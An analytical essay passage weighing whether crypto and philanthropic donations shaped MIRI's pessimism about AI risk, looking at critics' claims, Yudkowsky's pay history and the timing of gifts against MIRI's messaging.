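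Sacks went further and treated opinion polls as evidence that the money had worked. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction, so the billionaires' warnings about extinction can't be the main cause of their distrust. He added that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people believe in it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and sees enormous potential in the technology.

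Adelstein is right that a donor's wealth has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. But if many of the organisations that say it is dangerous depend on the same few people, their number should carry somewhat less weight.

None of these critics discusses MIRI's crypto gifts, though others may have. Weiss-Blatt names Buterin and Bankman-Fried, who both made their fortunes in crypto, but considers Open Philanthropy by far the largest funder. Techdirt's *2023*, an article on that year's "AI panic", also traces half a billion dollars mainly to Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from SFF, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Crypto donations to MIRI up to 2024 equal about 2.4 percent of the $1 billion Weiss-Blatt cites, and all donations to MIRI since 2013 equal about 6 percent.

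### Did donors choose the pessimism or cause it?

Donors might choose MIRI because it is pessimistic, which would be as ordinary as people worried about malaria giving to malaria charities. A more damaging possibility is that MIRI became or remained pessimistic because its donors liked that view.

The evidence that donors chose MIRI for its pessimism is mixed. Moskovitz gave $10 million a few months after the book came out, which fits that explanation. But Open Philanthropy, which he and Cari Tuna fund, has given MIRI only about $1 million since June 2022, the period when its message was bleakest. Buterin, a large crypto donor, is much less pessimistic than MIRI and has publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, partly because he disliked its campaigning, so he does not simply support the most alarmed groups.

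People who accuse MIRI of letting money shape its views usually focus on Yudkowsky. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* presents him as an example of "AI Panic as a Business". A disillusioned supporter argued online that MIRI should have changed its mind when the facts changed, but that doing so would have cut off its funding. Another commenter pointed out that if Yudkowsky and Nate Soares announced that the danger was very low, the donations would probably dry up and both would lose their jobs. This commenter was mainly objecting to such accusations, and wanted to show how easily people could make them against either side. Yudkowsky's pay seems at first to support the accusation. According to ProPublica, it more than tripled, from $166,490 in 2021 to $599,970 in 2024, while his public statements grew more pessimistic.

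The order of events makes it unlikely that donors were paying Yudkowsky to be gloomy. He published his bleakest posts in 2022, when he earned less than $190,000. His large raise came in 2023, when new donations were falling, and MIRI could afford it mainly because of gifts from 2021. His defenders point out that leading AI companies pay senior researchers more than $600,000, though that is still a very large salary for a charity.

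The pessimism in MIRI's statements grew most between 2021 and 2023. MIRI held no fundraisers in those years and ended each with more than $19 million, so it had rarely had less need to please donors. In December 2024 it still didn't know whether its new strategy would make fundraising easier or harder, although the case for that strategy was simpler to explain. If MIRI had chosen its message to attract money, it would probably have found out sooner.

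A simpler explanation for MIRI's pessimism is that it had spent years on research that didn't work and thought the rest of the field was avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* considered this a weak reason to despair. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and argued that sciences have often made sudden progress after long confusion. If that criticism is right, MIRI was too pessimistic, but not because of its donors.

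Yudkowsky has answered the charge by saying that he has already changed MIRI's public mission twice. The first time, he says, was in 2001, when he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress in AI, that alignment might be a problem. He also says that somebody once gave cryptocurrency to him rather than to MIRI, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely and to change his mind if he needed to. Only his account of that gift is public, and he could still feel loyal to the donor. But if his account is accurate, at least one crypto donor tried to make it easier for him to stop warning about AI.

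The critics are right that crypto money helped pay for MIRI's public warnings. The last $5.6 million of the MKR gift became available in 2025, the year the book came out. But the donor had given it four years earlier, when MIRI had no plans for a book and did not yet know its next strategy.
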